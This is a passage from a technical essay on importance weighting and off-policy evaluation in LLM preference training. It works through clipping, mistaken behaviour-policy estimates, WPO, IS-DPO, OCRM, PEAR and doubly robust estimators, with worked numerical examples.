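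A large weight can also be too small. If the sampler was the first b̂ run at a temperature of 0.7, C appeared less than 2% of the time and its true weight is about 27. The analyst's weight of 10 is already too low and gives an estimate of 0.30. Clipping at 5 lowers the estimate further, to 0.23. A developer therefore can't tell from the size of a weight whether clipping will reduce the error. Clipping probably helps when the reference was trained on filtered short summaries, because that reference gives long summaries too little probability and makes their weights too large. When an unrecorded low temperature or top-p setting made unlikely responses rarer still, their weights are already too small and clipping reduces them further.

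*Advantage Matching* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides an extreme example of an overstated probability. Its method trains a model partly on worked solutions from other sources and assumes that the source gave each solution a probability of about 1. If the source actually gave each token of a 200-token solution a probability of 0.9, the importance weight is 1.4 billion times too small. An upper cap can't correct this error because it can only lower weights. Adding the solutions still raised the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six mathematics benchmarks from 43.2% to 45.3%, though it changed the scores of two general-purpose models by less than a point.

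The average weight is a better indicator of wrong weights than the number of clipped weights. With correct weights and full overlap, its expected value is 1. In the example it is 1.53 under the b̂ that understates C and 0.79 under the b̂ that overstates C. The analyst has to check the average before clipping, because a cap of 5 lowers 1.53 to 1.03, which is close to 1 even though b̂ is still wrong. An average near 1 doesn't prove that the weights are correct, since errors on different responses can cancel.

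### Why learning suffers more than evaluation

In evaluation, π is fixed, so an error in b̂ matters only to the extent that π puts probability on the affected responses. Learning changes π to raise the estimated value, and the easiest way to do that may be to move probability onto a response whose weight is too large.

The unclipped objective is Σ π(y) · r(y) · b(y)/b̂(y), which is highest when all the probability is on the response with the largest r · b/b̂. Suppose b̂ is (0.85, 0.05, 0.10). The products for A, B and C are 0.14, 3.0 and 0.8, so training produces a policy that always gives B. The estimated value of this policy is 3.0, but its true value is 0.5. The estimate b̂ is exactly right for C, however, so using it to evaluate a policy that always gives C would produce the correct answer, 0.8.

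Clipping changes the objective to Σ b(y) · min(π(y)/b̂(y), τ) · r(y), so raising π(y) above τ · b̂(y) adds nothing to it. Even with the true b, a cap of 5 makes the objective prefer a policy that always gives B to one that always gives C, because B is three times as common in the log. The policy that gives B needs a weight of 3.3 and scores its true value of 0.5. The one that gives C needs a weight of 10, which the cap halves, so it scores 0.4 instead of its true value of 0.8.

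The best policy under the clipped objective can also be a mixture. The table compares the policies that maximise each objective, with probabilities in the order A, B, C.

| Denominator | Best policy without a cap | True value | Best policy with a cap of 5 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True b (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | (0, 0, 1) | 0.800 | (0, 0.50, 0.50) | 0.650 |
| b̂ = (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) | (0, 0, 1) | 0.800 | (0, 0.75, 0.25) | 0.575 |
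| b̂ = (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | (0, 1, 0) | 0.500 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.500 |
| b̂ = (0.85, 0.05, 0.10) | (0, 1, 0) | 0.500 | (0.25, 0.25, 0.50) | 0.575 |

In the last row, the policy that maximises the unclipped objective is (0, 1, 0), which always gives B even though C is better. The cap helps there because it limits B to a probability of 0.25, although another 0.25 then goes to A, the worst response. In the second row, the cap makes the learned policy worse, even though it nearly corrected the evaluation. With that row's b̂, C's estimated value was too high but C still ranked first, and the cap limits C to a probability of 0.25.

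Ionides notes that bias matters less when finding a maximum, if the bias varies slowly with the quantity being adjusted. Offline learning doesn't meet this condition. With the true b and a cap of 5, the bias is zero for the policy that always gives B and −0.4 for the policy that always gives C.

This caution is still useful when the log contains little data on rare responses. Suppose b gives each of 1,000 responses a probability of 1 in 10,000. A log of 10,000 records will contain about 264 of these responses at least twice. If one of them has two positive ratings, the unclipped estimate for a policy that always gives it is at least 2, although no policy's true value can exceed 1. Even with perfect weights, training would choose such a response because of luck. Capping the weights at 100 reduces the two ratings' contribution to the estimate from 2 to 0.02.

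Unlike the very rare responses, C appears in about 1,000 of the 10,000 records, so its good ratings are not luck. A fixed cap of 5 therefore gives up reward for no benefit if b is known. The √n cap of 100 blocks the very rare responses without affecting C, but it doesn't protect against a wrong b̂. With b̂ = (0.85, 0.05, 0.10), always giving B needs a weight of only 20, so training under this cap would still choose B. A developer with this much data would gain more from a better estimate of b than from a lower cap.

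### A health coach's reconstructed policy

In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, at most one of the 350 logged turns had a weight above the cap of 50, although the fitted b̂ was poorly calibrated. The logs come from conversations with seven students, who rated 280 of the turns. On each turn the coach chose one of four tool options (none, web search, code or email) and one of two styles, and the researchers multiplied the predicted probabilities of the two choices to get b̂.

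For an action that the target policy always takes, a weight reaches 50 only if b̂ is 0.02 or less. With eight possible actions, such small probabilities should be uncommon. The policy that always uses a tool draws the type of tool from the logged distribution, which also keeps its weights moderate.

The low clipping rate therefore reflects the small set of actions more than the accuracy of b̂. The average gap between predicted and observed frequencies was 0.157 for the tool and 0.050 for the style. If a tool choice has a true probability of 0.30 and the target policy always makes it, the correct weight is 3.3. An estimate that is 0.157 too high gives a weight of 2.2, and one that is 0.157 too low gives 7.0. All three weights are far below 50. Part of the measured gap may be noise, since 350 turns leave few in each range of predicted probabilities.

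The policy that always uses a tool had the highest estimated total reward, 0.304, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.001 to 0.524. The interval comes from resampling whole sessions, so it doesn't account for an error in b̂ that recurs in every resample. The same policy seemed to harm users with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, lowering their estimated satisfaction by 1.436 standard deviations compared with never using a tool. With seven users in four groups, that figure depends on a few people, and a calibration error averaged over all users could hide a larger one in a single group. I would treat the subgroup result as a reason to collect more data rather than a finding.

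### Different software, different probabilities

When sampling and training software compute different probabilities from the same model, the developer can often record the true b, because the sampling software computes the probability of each token it draws. Many pipelines instead use the training software's probabilities as b̂, which sets every weight to 1.

Wu and Xu (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, bound the resulting bias in the gradient, the direction in which training moves the model. Let b be the next-token distribution in the sampling software and π the one in the training software, and clip the ratio π/b to the range from 1 − c to 1 + c. The remaining bias is at most

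A · G · E[ Σ max(0, |π(y) − b(y)| − c · b(y)) ],

where the sum runs over tokens and the average over contexts. A limits how much better or worse than average a token can be, and G limits how strongly a token's log-probability responds to a change in the model. For a token with b = 0.10 and π = 0.13, a clip of 0.2 reduces the term from 0.03 to 0.01. At c = 0 every weight is 1 and the formula gives the bias of an uncorrected pipeline. Once c exceeds the largest deviation of any ratio from 1, the bias is zero.

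The table shows the bias measured for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 short questions, as a share of the gradient's size. High-precision calculations served as the training software. BF16 and FP16 are 16-bit number formats, FP8 is an 8-bit format, and vLLM is a widely used program for generating text.

| Sampling software | Sampled tokens with a ratio off by more than 0.20 | Bias, no correction | Bias, c = 0.10 | Bias, c = 0.20 |
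|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, FP16 | 0.00% | 0.41% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| vLLM, BF16 | 0.23% | 3.08% | 0.57% | 0.05% |
| Hugging Face, FP8 weights | 10.65% | 11.42% | 8.18% | 5.47% |

For the 16-bit formats, a clipped correction removes nearly all the bias. With FP8 weights, about half the bias remains at c = 0.20, because many ratios lie outside the range. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, already ignores some tokens whose ratios have moved too far from 1. If the denominator of these ratios comes from the sampling software, the mismatch uses up part of the permitted range before training has changed the model.

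These measurements cover only the first token of each answer from one model, with an artificial reward and the gradient taken at the model's output. Wu and Xu did not test complete training runs. Whole responses would be harder to correct. The KL divergence for vLLM with BF16 averaged 0.000625 per token. If later tokens behave the same way and their errors are independent, the ratio for a 200-token response would typically be off by a factor of about 1.6, and roughly two thirds of responses would fall outside a clip of 0.2.

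Clipping can make long responses count for less than they should, even when every denominator is correct. Do and colleagues weight whole responses by the ratio between the model in training and a copy running in vLLM, and they observe that these weights usually fall as responses get longer. Most tokens drawn from b are slightly less likely under π, and these small differences compound when the token ratios are multiplied. The average weight still equals 1, because a few responses have very large weights. A cap lowers only those large weights, which reduces the average. At the BF16 level of mismatch, with roughly normal log-weights, a cap of 5 would leave the average weight of 200-token responses almost unchanged but lower it to about 0.63 for 3,000-token responses.

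## Importance-weighted preference training

The weights in the previous section multiply the reward of a single response. Preference data contain pairs of responses, and several methods multiply the training loss on each pair by a weight. The aim is to train on old comparisons as if the current model had written both responses.

Suppose that b generates the two responses independently. The probability of a record is then b(y_w) · b(y_l) times the chance that the judge prefers y_w. If π had generated the responses, π would replace b and the judge's part would stay the same. Dividing one probability by the other gives the importance weight of a pair:

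w = [π(y_w)/b(y_w)] · [π(y_l)/b(y_l)].

Like the pair counts in DPO, these weights affect the ideal optimum only when the model can't fit every pair.

The three-response example shows how much the choice of weight changes the emphasis on each pair. The data come from b = (0.60, 0.30, 0.10), the current policy is π = (0.20, 0.30, 0.50), and the mistaken estimate of b is b̂ = (0.70, 0.25, 0.05). The table gives each pair's share of the total weight, excluding pairs of identical responses. Each row after the exact correction shows a choice discussed below.

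| Weight on each pair | A and B | A and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 22.2% | 11.1% |
| Product of π/b (exact correction) | 19.4% | 32.3% | 48.4% |
| Product of π | 50.7% | 28.2% | 21.1% |
| Product of π/b̂ | 10.4% | 28.9% | 60.7% |
| Product of π/b̂, capped at 2.7 | 20.1% | 53.2% | 26.6% |
| Product of π/b, to the power 0.001 | 66.6% | 22.2% | 11.1% |

### What goes in the denominator

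Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO), which Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced in *WPO*, has no behaviour policy in the denominator. It multiplies the DPO loss on each pair by u(y_w) · u(y_l), where

u(y) = π(y)^(1/T)

and T is the number of tokens in the response. This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Training treats the weight as a constant. Otherwise the model could lower the loss simply by making every logged response unlikely.

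Zhou and colleagues justify omitting the denominator with a thought experiment in which one picks a prompt from the dataset, draws two responses from π, and keeps the pair only if the dataset contains a label for it. After enough draws, each logged pair appears in proportion to π(y_w) · π(y_l), regardless of b.

In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) object to weighting the logged pairs by π. The pairs came from b, so the weighted average counts each response in proportion to b · π. This matches an average over π only if b gave every response the same probability.

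The thought experiment concerns an average over the pairs that π would produce again from a fixed list, while the objection concerns an average over everything that π might write. The two averages are equal when the list contains every possible pair exactly once. But a log of text contains only a tiny fraction of the possible responses, and the number of distinct responses of each kind in the log still depends on b.

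For example, suppose that b writes 90% of its summaries as statements and 10% as questions, while π uses each form half the time. Within each form, a million texts are equally likely. Every logged summary then has the same probability under π, so weighting by π leaves statements with 90% of the total weight. Dividing each weight by the summary's probability under b would give each form half. The objection therefore holds for the kind of data developers use with WPO.

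Ackermann and colleagues accept that it may be reasonable to assume a uniform sampler when b is unavailable. It is unavailable for UltraFeedback, on which Zhou and colleagues trained. Omitting b also avoids the very large errors that a bad estimate can cause in long responses. In the table, though, even the mistaken b̂ gives shares closer to those from the exact correction than π alone does.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) do use a denominator in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*. Their method, IS-DAAs, applies to DPO and similar losses, and the DPO version is called IS-DPO. It multiplies the DPO loss on each pair by

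w = [π(y_w)/ref(y_w)] · [π(y_l)/ref(y_l)].

The reference model now serves as the anchor in the DPO loss and also supplies the denominator of the weight. If it also generated the data, and it assigns nonzero probability to the same responses as π, the weighted loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss on fresh pairs from π.

The reason for wanting fresh pairs is regularisation. Let ρ be log(π(y_w)/ref(y_w)) − log(π(y_l)/ref(y_l)). Near ρ = 0, where training starts, the unweighted DPO loss is approximately

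log 2 − βρ/2 + β²ρ²/8.

The linear term pushes the preferred response up relative to the rejected one, and the squared term limits the change. When the pairs come from π, the gradient of the squared term is proportional to the gradient of KL(π ‖ ref), so DPO penalises distance from the reference as intended. When the pairs come from the reference, this proportionality fails as π moves away from it. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with four possible responses. At low β, the gradient of the unweighted squared term could point away from the KL gradient, while the gradient of the weighted term stayed closely aligned with it.

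Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling (OCRM), the method of Ackermann and colleagues, applies the weights to a reward model instead of a policy. In ordinary RLHF, the reward model learns from responses written by the supervised model and then scores responses from a policy that keeps changing. Its scores become less accurate as the policy moves, and the policy learns to exploit the errors, a problem known as overoptimization. OCRM refits the reward model R on the same labelled pairs with the loss

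−w · log σ( R(y_w) − R(y_l) ),

where w is the exact weight, with the supervised model as b. No new responses or labels are necessary. The developer trains the policy for a while, computes the weights, refits the reward model and continues, usually for two or three rounds.

### When the reference did not write the responses

IS-DPO starts training with π equal to the reference, so every weight starts at 1. This is correct if the reference generated the responses. If another model, b, generated them, the exact weight for each response would start at ref/b, but IS-DPO doesn't make this adjustment. Its weights measure how far π has moved from the reference rather than its distance from b.

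The TL;DR policy gives its summaries, on average, e^19 times the probability that its supervised starting point does. If that starting point is the reference, a pair of these summaries should begin with a weight of about e^−38. With exact weights, the pair would have almost no effect on training until the model moved towards it, but IS-DPO trains on it at full strength from the first step.

This can reverse what the model learns. In Gopalan and colleagues' counterexample, DPO made the best response less likely because the sampler rarely produced it. Exact weights would prevent this by replacing the sampler's pair counts with those expected under π, which stays close to the uniform reference when β is large. Weights of π/ref stay close to 1 and barely change the counts, so training still makes the best response less likely. WPO's weights would also be nearly equal across pairs, so they would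 not prevent the failure either.

In part of their evaluation, Nguyen and colleagues trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and on UltraFeedback, with a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B as the reference. Meta released Llama 3.2 3B after both datasets appeared, so the reference can't have generated the responses in either. The unbiasedness theorem therefore doesn't cover those runs.

For OCRM, Ackermann and colleagues prove a bound on how much worse the refitted reward model is than the best one in its class, measured on pairs from π. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess loss is at most

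4 · W · R_n + W · C · √(2 ln(2/δ)/n).

Here n is the number of pairs, W is the largest possible weight and C is the largest possible loss on one pair. R_n is the Rademacher complexity of the reward models, a measure of how easily they can fit random labels. For a fixed W, both terms shrink as the data grow. An unweighted reward model has no such guarantee, because more data from b only bring it closer to the best model for b.

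The factor W makes the bound much weaker for text. The language model experiments used 278,496 pairs. With δ = 0.05, the square root is about 0.005, so the bound exceeds C and is uninformative once W passes 194. A pair of 106-token responses reaches that weight if its token ratios average just 1.025. The bound shows why large weights are dangerous, but it guarantees little about exact weights on full responses.

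The bound also assumes that the denominator is correct. With an estimate b̂ in the denominator, the refitted model approaches the best reward model for responses whose probabilities are proportional to π · b/b̂, and more pairs would only bring it closer to that wrong target. Ackermann and colleagues say their method is limited because it requires the supervised policy's probability for every training response, and they leave data from other policies for future work. They met this requirement in their experiments by generating all the pairs from their own supervised model at temperature 1, so their results don't measure the harm from a wrong denominator.

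### How the weights stay in range

All three methods change the weights enough to alter what the weights correct. WPO takes the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Suppose two 200-token responses have geometric means of 0.5 and 0.4. Their full probabilities differ by a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁹, but WPO gives them weights of 0.5 and 0.4, which keeps their order and removes nearly all of the difference.

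WPO also adjusts for the model's confidence. On an open-ended prompt, even the model's own responses have low token probabilities, so the plain weight would make the whole prompt count for less. The default version, called sampled alignment, divides each token's probability by the sum of the squared probabilities of all possible next tokens. That sum is the average probability of a token drawn from the model. If three possible tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the sum is 0.46 and their factors are about 1.30, 0.65 and 0.22. A greedy version divides by the highest probability, giving about 1, 0.5 and 0.17. Both adjustments are calculated from π, so they don't supply the missing b.

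IS-DPO caps the weight of the whole pair at a constant ε. Nguyen and colleagues' formula takes the larger of the ratio and ε, which would set a minimum, but their abstract describes a maximum, which also fits their discussion of large weights. In their summarization experiments, the best setting was log ε = 1, a cap of about 2.7 if the logarithm is natural. With this cap, a pair's weight can grow by at most a factor of 2.7 if π has become more likely to write it, but can fall almost to zero if π has become much less likely to write it. In the three-response example, the cap reduces the share of the B and C pair from 60.7% to 26.6%, below the correct share of 48.4%.

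OCRM flattens its weights far more. It replaces π/b, taken over the pair, with π/(0.9b + 0.1π), which can't exceed 10, and then raises the result to the power 0.001. The largest possible weight is therefore 10^0.001, or about 1.0023. If the policy has become e^50 times less likely than b to write a pair, the weight is still about 0.95.

Ackermann and colleagues describe the power 0.001 as roughly a geometric mean of the token ratios for their 106-token responses. But a geometric mean would need a power of about 0.01 for one response, or 0.005 across both responses in a pair. At 0.01, a log-ratio of −50 would give a weight of 0.61, a noticeable correction. At 0.001, the correction almost disappears. The last row of the table shows that no pair's share changes by more than 0.1 percentage points, while the exact correction would more than quadruple the share of B and C.

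### Results against unweighted training

Zhou and colleagues compared WPO with DPO on UltraFeedback, averaging five runs of each. They scored the models by length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. For a supervised Mistral 7B model, DPO raised the score from 9.5% to 20.6% and WPO raised it to 24.4%. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, DPO raised the score from 26.0% to 28.2% and WPO raised it to 33.8%. In longer training, the Mistral model's performance fell sharply after two epochs of DPO but stayed steady through five epochs of WPO.

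The gains didn't extend to every skill. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the Llama model scored 75.8% before preference training. After training on a mixture of its own responses and GPT-4 Turbo's, it scored 75.1% with DPO and 66.7% with WPO.

Nguyen and colleagues found that IS-DPO mainly prevented late deterioration. In summarization with β = 0.01, several competing methods peaked after 30–40% of the data and then got worse, while IS-DPO kept improving or levelled off. On Anthropic's data, GPT-4 preferred IS-DPO's answers to the dataset's preferred responses 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO. Both figures are averages over three seeds, with standard deviations below one point. On AlpacaEval 2, IS-DPO scored 6.33% and DPO 5.81%, a difference of about four prompts out of 805.

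Ackermann and colleagues compared OCRM with DPO, WPO and PPO. They used a large reward model instead of human judges to label the training pairs and evaluate the final answers. The table gives win rates against each dataset's reference responses. The first four columns are for summarization and the last two are for short chatbot instructions. The first column averages three seeds, and the others use one seed each. The 6.9B runs used GRPO, a related reinforcement learning algorithm, instead of PPO.

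| Method | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Pythia 1B, chat | Qwen2.5 1.5B, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.7% | 64.8% | 70.3% | 76.1% | 12.4% | 67.6% |
| WPO | 47.0% | 64.5% | 71.5% | 77.1% | 10.9% | 64.5% |
| PPO or GRPO | 62.9% | 47.3% | 64.9% | 80.5% | 21.3% | 66.1% |
| OCRM, two rounds | 71.4% | 63.4% | 78.6% | 87.7% | 25.3% | 68.5% |
| OCRM, three rounds | 73.6% | 75.4% | 79.8% | 89.6% | 24.5% | 69.5% |

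Three rounds of OCRM gave a higher win rate than PPO or GRPO in every column, and in summarization all three methods used the same number of generated samples. The higher win rate also held when GPT-4.1 Nano replaced the large reward model, with three rounds of OCRM winning 70.4% of comparisons and PPO winning 57.0%.

WPO beat DPO in three of the six columns of Ackermann and colleagues' results and did worse in the other three, although they write that it consistently improved on DPO. They used only the plain length-normalised weight from the public code, without sampled alignment, which adjusts for confidence. In the original WPO experiments on Mistral, this plain version scored 22.0%, compared with 20.6% for DPO and 24.4% for the full method. More than half of WPO's gain there came from the confidence adjustment, which is unrelated to the behaviour policy.

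### How much of the gain comes from the correction

OCRM changes more than the reward model's weights. After each round it also moves the KL anchor from the original supervised model to the current policy, and it resets the value function (PPO's running prediction of future reward) and the optimiser. Ackermann and colleagues tested some of these changes separately on Pythia 1B summarization, with a single seed each:

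| Training run | Win rate |
|---|---|
| PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with resets | 60.0% |
| PPO with a moved KL anchor | 67.5% |
| OCRM, two rounds | 68.6% |
| OCRM, three rounds | 71.7% |

Two rounds of OCRM gained 9.0 points over PPO. The anchor isn't part of the off-policy correction, but moving it while keeping the original reward model accounts for 7.9 of those points, and for about two thirds of the gain from three rounds.

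The 1.1 points remaining after two rounds are well within the variation between seeds. In the main experiment, the standard deviation across seeds was 2.7 points for PPO and 2.9 for two rounds of OCRM. The 4.2 points remaining after three rounds are harder to attribute to seed variation, but they also come from single runs.

Even a real remainder wouldn't show that the weights caused it. Refitting the reward model changes its errors somewhat, and a policy that had learned to exploit the old errors might improve for that reason alone. The missing control would refit the reward model with equal weights and keep the moved anchor and the resets. Weights between about 0.95 and 1.002 are so close to equal that this control could plausibly match OCRM.

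A test of different powers supports this suspicion. With two rounds and no mixing of π into the denominator, the win rates were 74.3% at a power of 0.001, 70.0% at 0.003, 74.3% at 0.01 and 72.2% at 0.03, compared with 64.4% for PPO. At a log-ratio of −50, the weight falls from 0.95 to 0.22 across this range. If the correction caused the improvement, raising the power thirtyfold should have had some steady effect, but the win rates fell, rose and fell again by amounts similar to the variation between seeds.

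The best evidence for the correction itself comes from a small artificial task with two-dimensional actions, where Ackermann and colleagues used the full weights. The reward model had only four hidden units, so it couldn't fit the true reward everywhere. Refitting it near the current policy made it more accurate there, and the policy came close to the optimum in three rounds while ordinary PPO stagnated. Correct weights can therefore help when the sampler is known and the action space is small. The language experiments also had a known sampler, but they only tested weights far below full strength.

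The later paper *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) explains how moving the anchor could help without importance weights. They call this change a reference reset. They find that it leads training to flatter optima, where small changes to the model's parameters reduce the reward only slightly, and that the reward model ranks responses more accurately there. Their theory assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, so the evidence for language models is experimental. Replacing the KL penalty with a direct penalty on the size of the gradient works better across their experiments, and it doesn't need a behaviour policy either.

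Three rounds of OCRM took 653 minutes on eight A100 GPUs, compared with 549 minutes for ordinary PPO. Moving the anchor adds almost no time, so nearly all of the extra 104 minutes goes to computing weights and refitting the reward model.

The evidence for WPO also suggests that it does not work purely as an off-policy correction. The exact weight needs a factor for each response, because both should be treated as if they were sampled from π. Zhou and colleagues tried each factor alone. Weighting only by the rejected response worked about as well as full WPO, while weighting only by the preferred response did worse than plain DPO in most settings. The benefit may come from not lowering the probability of rejected responses that the model already rarely generates.

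If WPO helps because it simulates data from the model being trained, fresh data from that model should work at least as well. This was true for Llama 3 Instruct. The Mistral model, however, did slightly better with weighted UltraFeedback responses than with its own, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to the lower quality of its outputs. With reweighting, a weak model can still train on good responses from stronger models, which its own samples would not include.

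Experiments with IS-DPO suggest that its main effect is to stop training. Nguyen and colleagues report that the average ratio π/ref fell during training. The average stays at 1 when the weights are exact and there is enough data to cover π. A falling average means that the log contains few of the responses that are now likely under π, so the weights no longer reproduce an average over π. As the weights on the other logged pairs shrink, so does their loss, and the model changes less and less.

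In summarization with little regularisation, the square root of the KL divergence settled at about 5.5, so the divergence was about 30. On a geometric average, a response from π was around 10¹³ times as likely under π as under the reference. No dataset sampled from the reference would contain enough such responses for importance weighting to work, with or without a cap. Nguyen and colleagues call the resulting bias a "blessing in disguise" because it acts like early stopping without an evaluation set. This is useful, but a rule that just reduces the weight of pairs that have become unlikely under π might do the same.

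### An experiment that swaps the denominator

None of these experiments replaced a correct denominator with a wrong one while keeping the data and method fixed. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes that comparison for supervised fine-tuning. Its method, PEAR, trains a model on another model's correct solutions so that it improves more in later reinforcement learning. PEAR multiplies the loss on each token by the product of π/b over all the tokens that follow, with a small discount for distance. A token therefore counts for less if the model being trained would be unlikely to write what follows it.

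Qwen3-8B generated the training solutions to a set of logic puzzles, so its probabilities were the correct denominator for the importance weights. Zhang and colleagues then used other Qwen3 models as the estimate b̂. After reinforcement learning, every substitute gave much better results than unweighted fine-tuning. The best substitute, Qwen3-32B, matched the true behaviour policy when the trained model had one attempt per puzzle and came within a few points of it with eight attempts.

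The form of the weight seems to matter more than the accuracy of its denominator. In their mathematics experiments, Zhang and colleagues also tried weighting each token by its own ratio alone, with the true b as the denominator. For Qwen3-8B-Base, these single-token weights gave an average accuracy of 30% after reinforcement learning, compared with 36% without weights and 41% with the product of the ratios over later tokens.

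PEAR's clipping helps explain why a substitute can work so well. The method limits the logarithm of each token ratio to between −0.08 and 0.3 before multiplying the ratios together. A token that is a thousand times less likely under π than under b contributes a factor of 0.92, the same as one that is 10% less likely. Replacing b with b̂ can change a token's factor by at most 46%, and often won't change it at all because both ratios fall below the lower limit. This prevents a few badly estimated tokens from dominating the weight, although small errors in the same direction can still add up over many tokens.

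The substitutes were also closely related to the true sampler. A supervised model trained on filtered short summaries would be a harder test. The outcome measured was accuracy after further training, which can improve even when the weighted loss is a biased estimate of the loss under π.

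## Doubly robust estimation when both models are wrong

The doubly robust estimator corrects the direct method's estimate with a weighted average of the outcome model's errors on the logged responses. If either the outcome model or the estimated behaviour policy b̂ is right, the estimate approaches the true value as the log grows.

With preference data, neither model is likely to be exactly right. Combining them can do better or worse than using one alone, depending mostly on how b̂ errs on rare responses.

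### A bias with two factors

Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao introduced the standard form of the estimator in 1994 for missing-data problems with one outcome per unit. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, apply it to the value of a policy. For a single prompt, let r(y) be the true expected reward of response y and r̂(y) the outcome model's prediction. The estimator has the same form as the one that counting responses produced:

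Σ π(y) · r̂(y) + (1/n) Σᵢ [π(yᵢ)/b̂(yᵢ)] · (rᵢ − r̂(yᵢ)).

Suppose that both models come from separate data, so they are fixed before the analyst opens the log. The log contains response y with probability b(y), so the expected correction is Σ π(y) · [b(y)/b̂(y)] · [r(y) − r̂(y)]. Adding the direct method's estimate and subtracting the true value, Σ π(y) · r(y), leaves

bias = Σ π(y) · [b(y)/b̂(y) − 1] · [r(y) − r̂(y)].

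The first bracket is zero for every response if b̂ equals b, and the second is zero for every response if r̂ equals r. With many prompts, the bias is the average of this sum over prompts. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) adds that π must not depend on the records used in the correction either, so a policy trained on a log needs fresh data for an unbiased evaluation.

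The formula also gives the error when both models are wrong. On its own, the direct method has an error of −π(y) · [r(y) − r̂(y)] on each response. The correction changes the factor of −1 to b/b̂ − 1, which is smaller in magnitude whenever b̂ is more than half of b. Overstating b by any amount only makes the correction too weak, but understating it by more than half makes the correction overshoot by more than the direct method's original error.

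In the three-response example, suppose the outcome model predicts rewards of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 for A, B and C. Their true rewards are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the true value of π is 0.59. The last column divides the correction by the average weight.

| Denominator | Direct method | Importance weighting | Doubly robust | Doubly robust, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True b (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) | 0.510 | 0.590 | 0.590 | 0.590 |
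| b̂ = (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) | 0.510 | 1.014 | 0.693 | 0.629 |
| b̂ = (0.50, 0.30, 0.20) | 0.510 | 0.398 | 0.536 | 0.543 |

With the first mistaken b̂, the doubly robust estimate is off by 0.103, compared with 0.424 for weighting alone and 0.080 for the direct method. Most of the doubly robust error comes from response C. The outcome model's prediction for C is too low, which lowers the direct estimate by 0.1. Because b̂ is exactly half of b there, the correction adds 0.2, leaving an error of 0.1 in the other direction. The direct method also has an error of +0.02 on A, which happens to offset part of its error on C, but the correction removes nearly all of that offset.

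With the second mistaken b̂, which overstates C's probability, the combination does better than either of its parts. Waernbaum and Pazzagli (2017), in *Model misspecification and bias for inverse probability weighting and doubly robust estimators*, derive conditions under which combining two wrong models gives less bias than weighting alone. They find that the combination usually has less bias if the outcome model is only moderately wrong, but they still advise care with the propensity score because its error affects all of these biases.

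An outcome model can also reduce the variance. With 10,000 yes-or-no ratings and the true b, even this inaccurate outcome model cuts the standard error from 0.0135 to 0.0076. With the first mistaken b̂, the standard error is 0.0144. The bias is about seven times as large, so an ordinary confidence interval would exclude the true value.

Long responses make overshooting much more likely. In the earlier example of a 200-token response whose weight is 7.3 times its correct value, the doubly robust estimate's error on that response is 6.3 times the outcome model's error. The direct method's error would equal the outcome model's.

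### Kang and Schafer's simulation

The best-known test of two wrong models is a simulation by Kang and Schafer (2007), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*. It is a missing-data problem. Each unit has four independent standard normal covariates, z₁ to z₄, and an outcome

y = 210 + 27.4z₁ + 13.7z₂ + 13.7z₃ + 13.7z₄ + ε,

where ε is standard normal noise. The analyst sees y with probability

b = 1 / [1 + exp(z₁ − 0.5z₂ + 0.25z₃ + 0.1z₄)]

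and wants the average outcome of all units, which is 210. About half the outcomes are missing. The average is 200 among the units with visible outcomes and 220 among the rest, because high outcomes tend to go missing. In policy terms, π always chooses to observe the outcome, so the importance weight is 1/b.

If the analyst saw the z's, a linear regression for y and a logistic regression for b would both be correct. Instead the analyst sees four transformed covariates:

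- x₁ = exp(z₁/2)
- x₂ = z₂/(1 + exp(z₁)) + 10
- x₃ = (z₁z₃/25 + 0.6)³
- x₄ = (z₂ + z₄ + 20)²

Linear and logistic regressions on the x's are both wrong, but they appear to fit well. In a sample of 200 units, the outcome regression explained 81% of the variation in y, and the residuals showed little sign of misspecification. Each wrong model's linear predictors correlated at about 0.9 with those of the correct model.

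Kang and Schafer drew 1,000 samples of 200 units and another 1,000 samples of 1,000 units. The table gives the bias and the root-mean-square error (RMSE) of each method when every model it uses is wrong.

| Method | Bias, n = 200 | RMSE, n = 200 | Bias, n = 1,000 | RMSE, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome regression alone (direct method) | −0.57 | 3.26 | −0.84 | 1.72 |
| Self-normalised weighting | 1.58 | 8.35 | 5.05 | 12.10 |
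| Weighting to match the units with missing outcomes | 0.61 | 5.99 | 3.22 | 7.29 |
| Averages within five groups of b̂ | −2.82 | 4.28 | −2.87 | 3.19 |
| Averages within 25 groups of b̂ and predicted y | −2.00 | 3.82 | −2.10 | 2.53 |
| Standard doubly robust | −5.12 | 12.96 | −21.03 | 157.21 |
| Regression weighted by 1/b̂ | −2.20 | 3.83 | −2.99 | 3.33 |
| Regression with indicators for five groups of b̂ | −1.27 | 3.51 | −1.49 | 2.10 |
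| Regression with 1/b̂ as a covariate | −4,236 | 130,000 | −7,527 | 230,000 |

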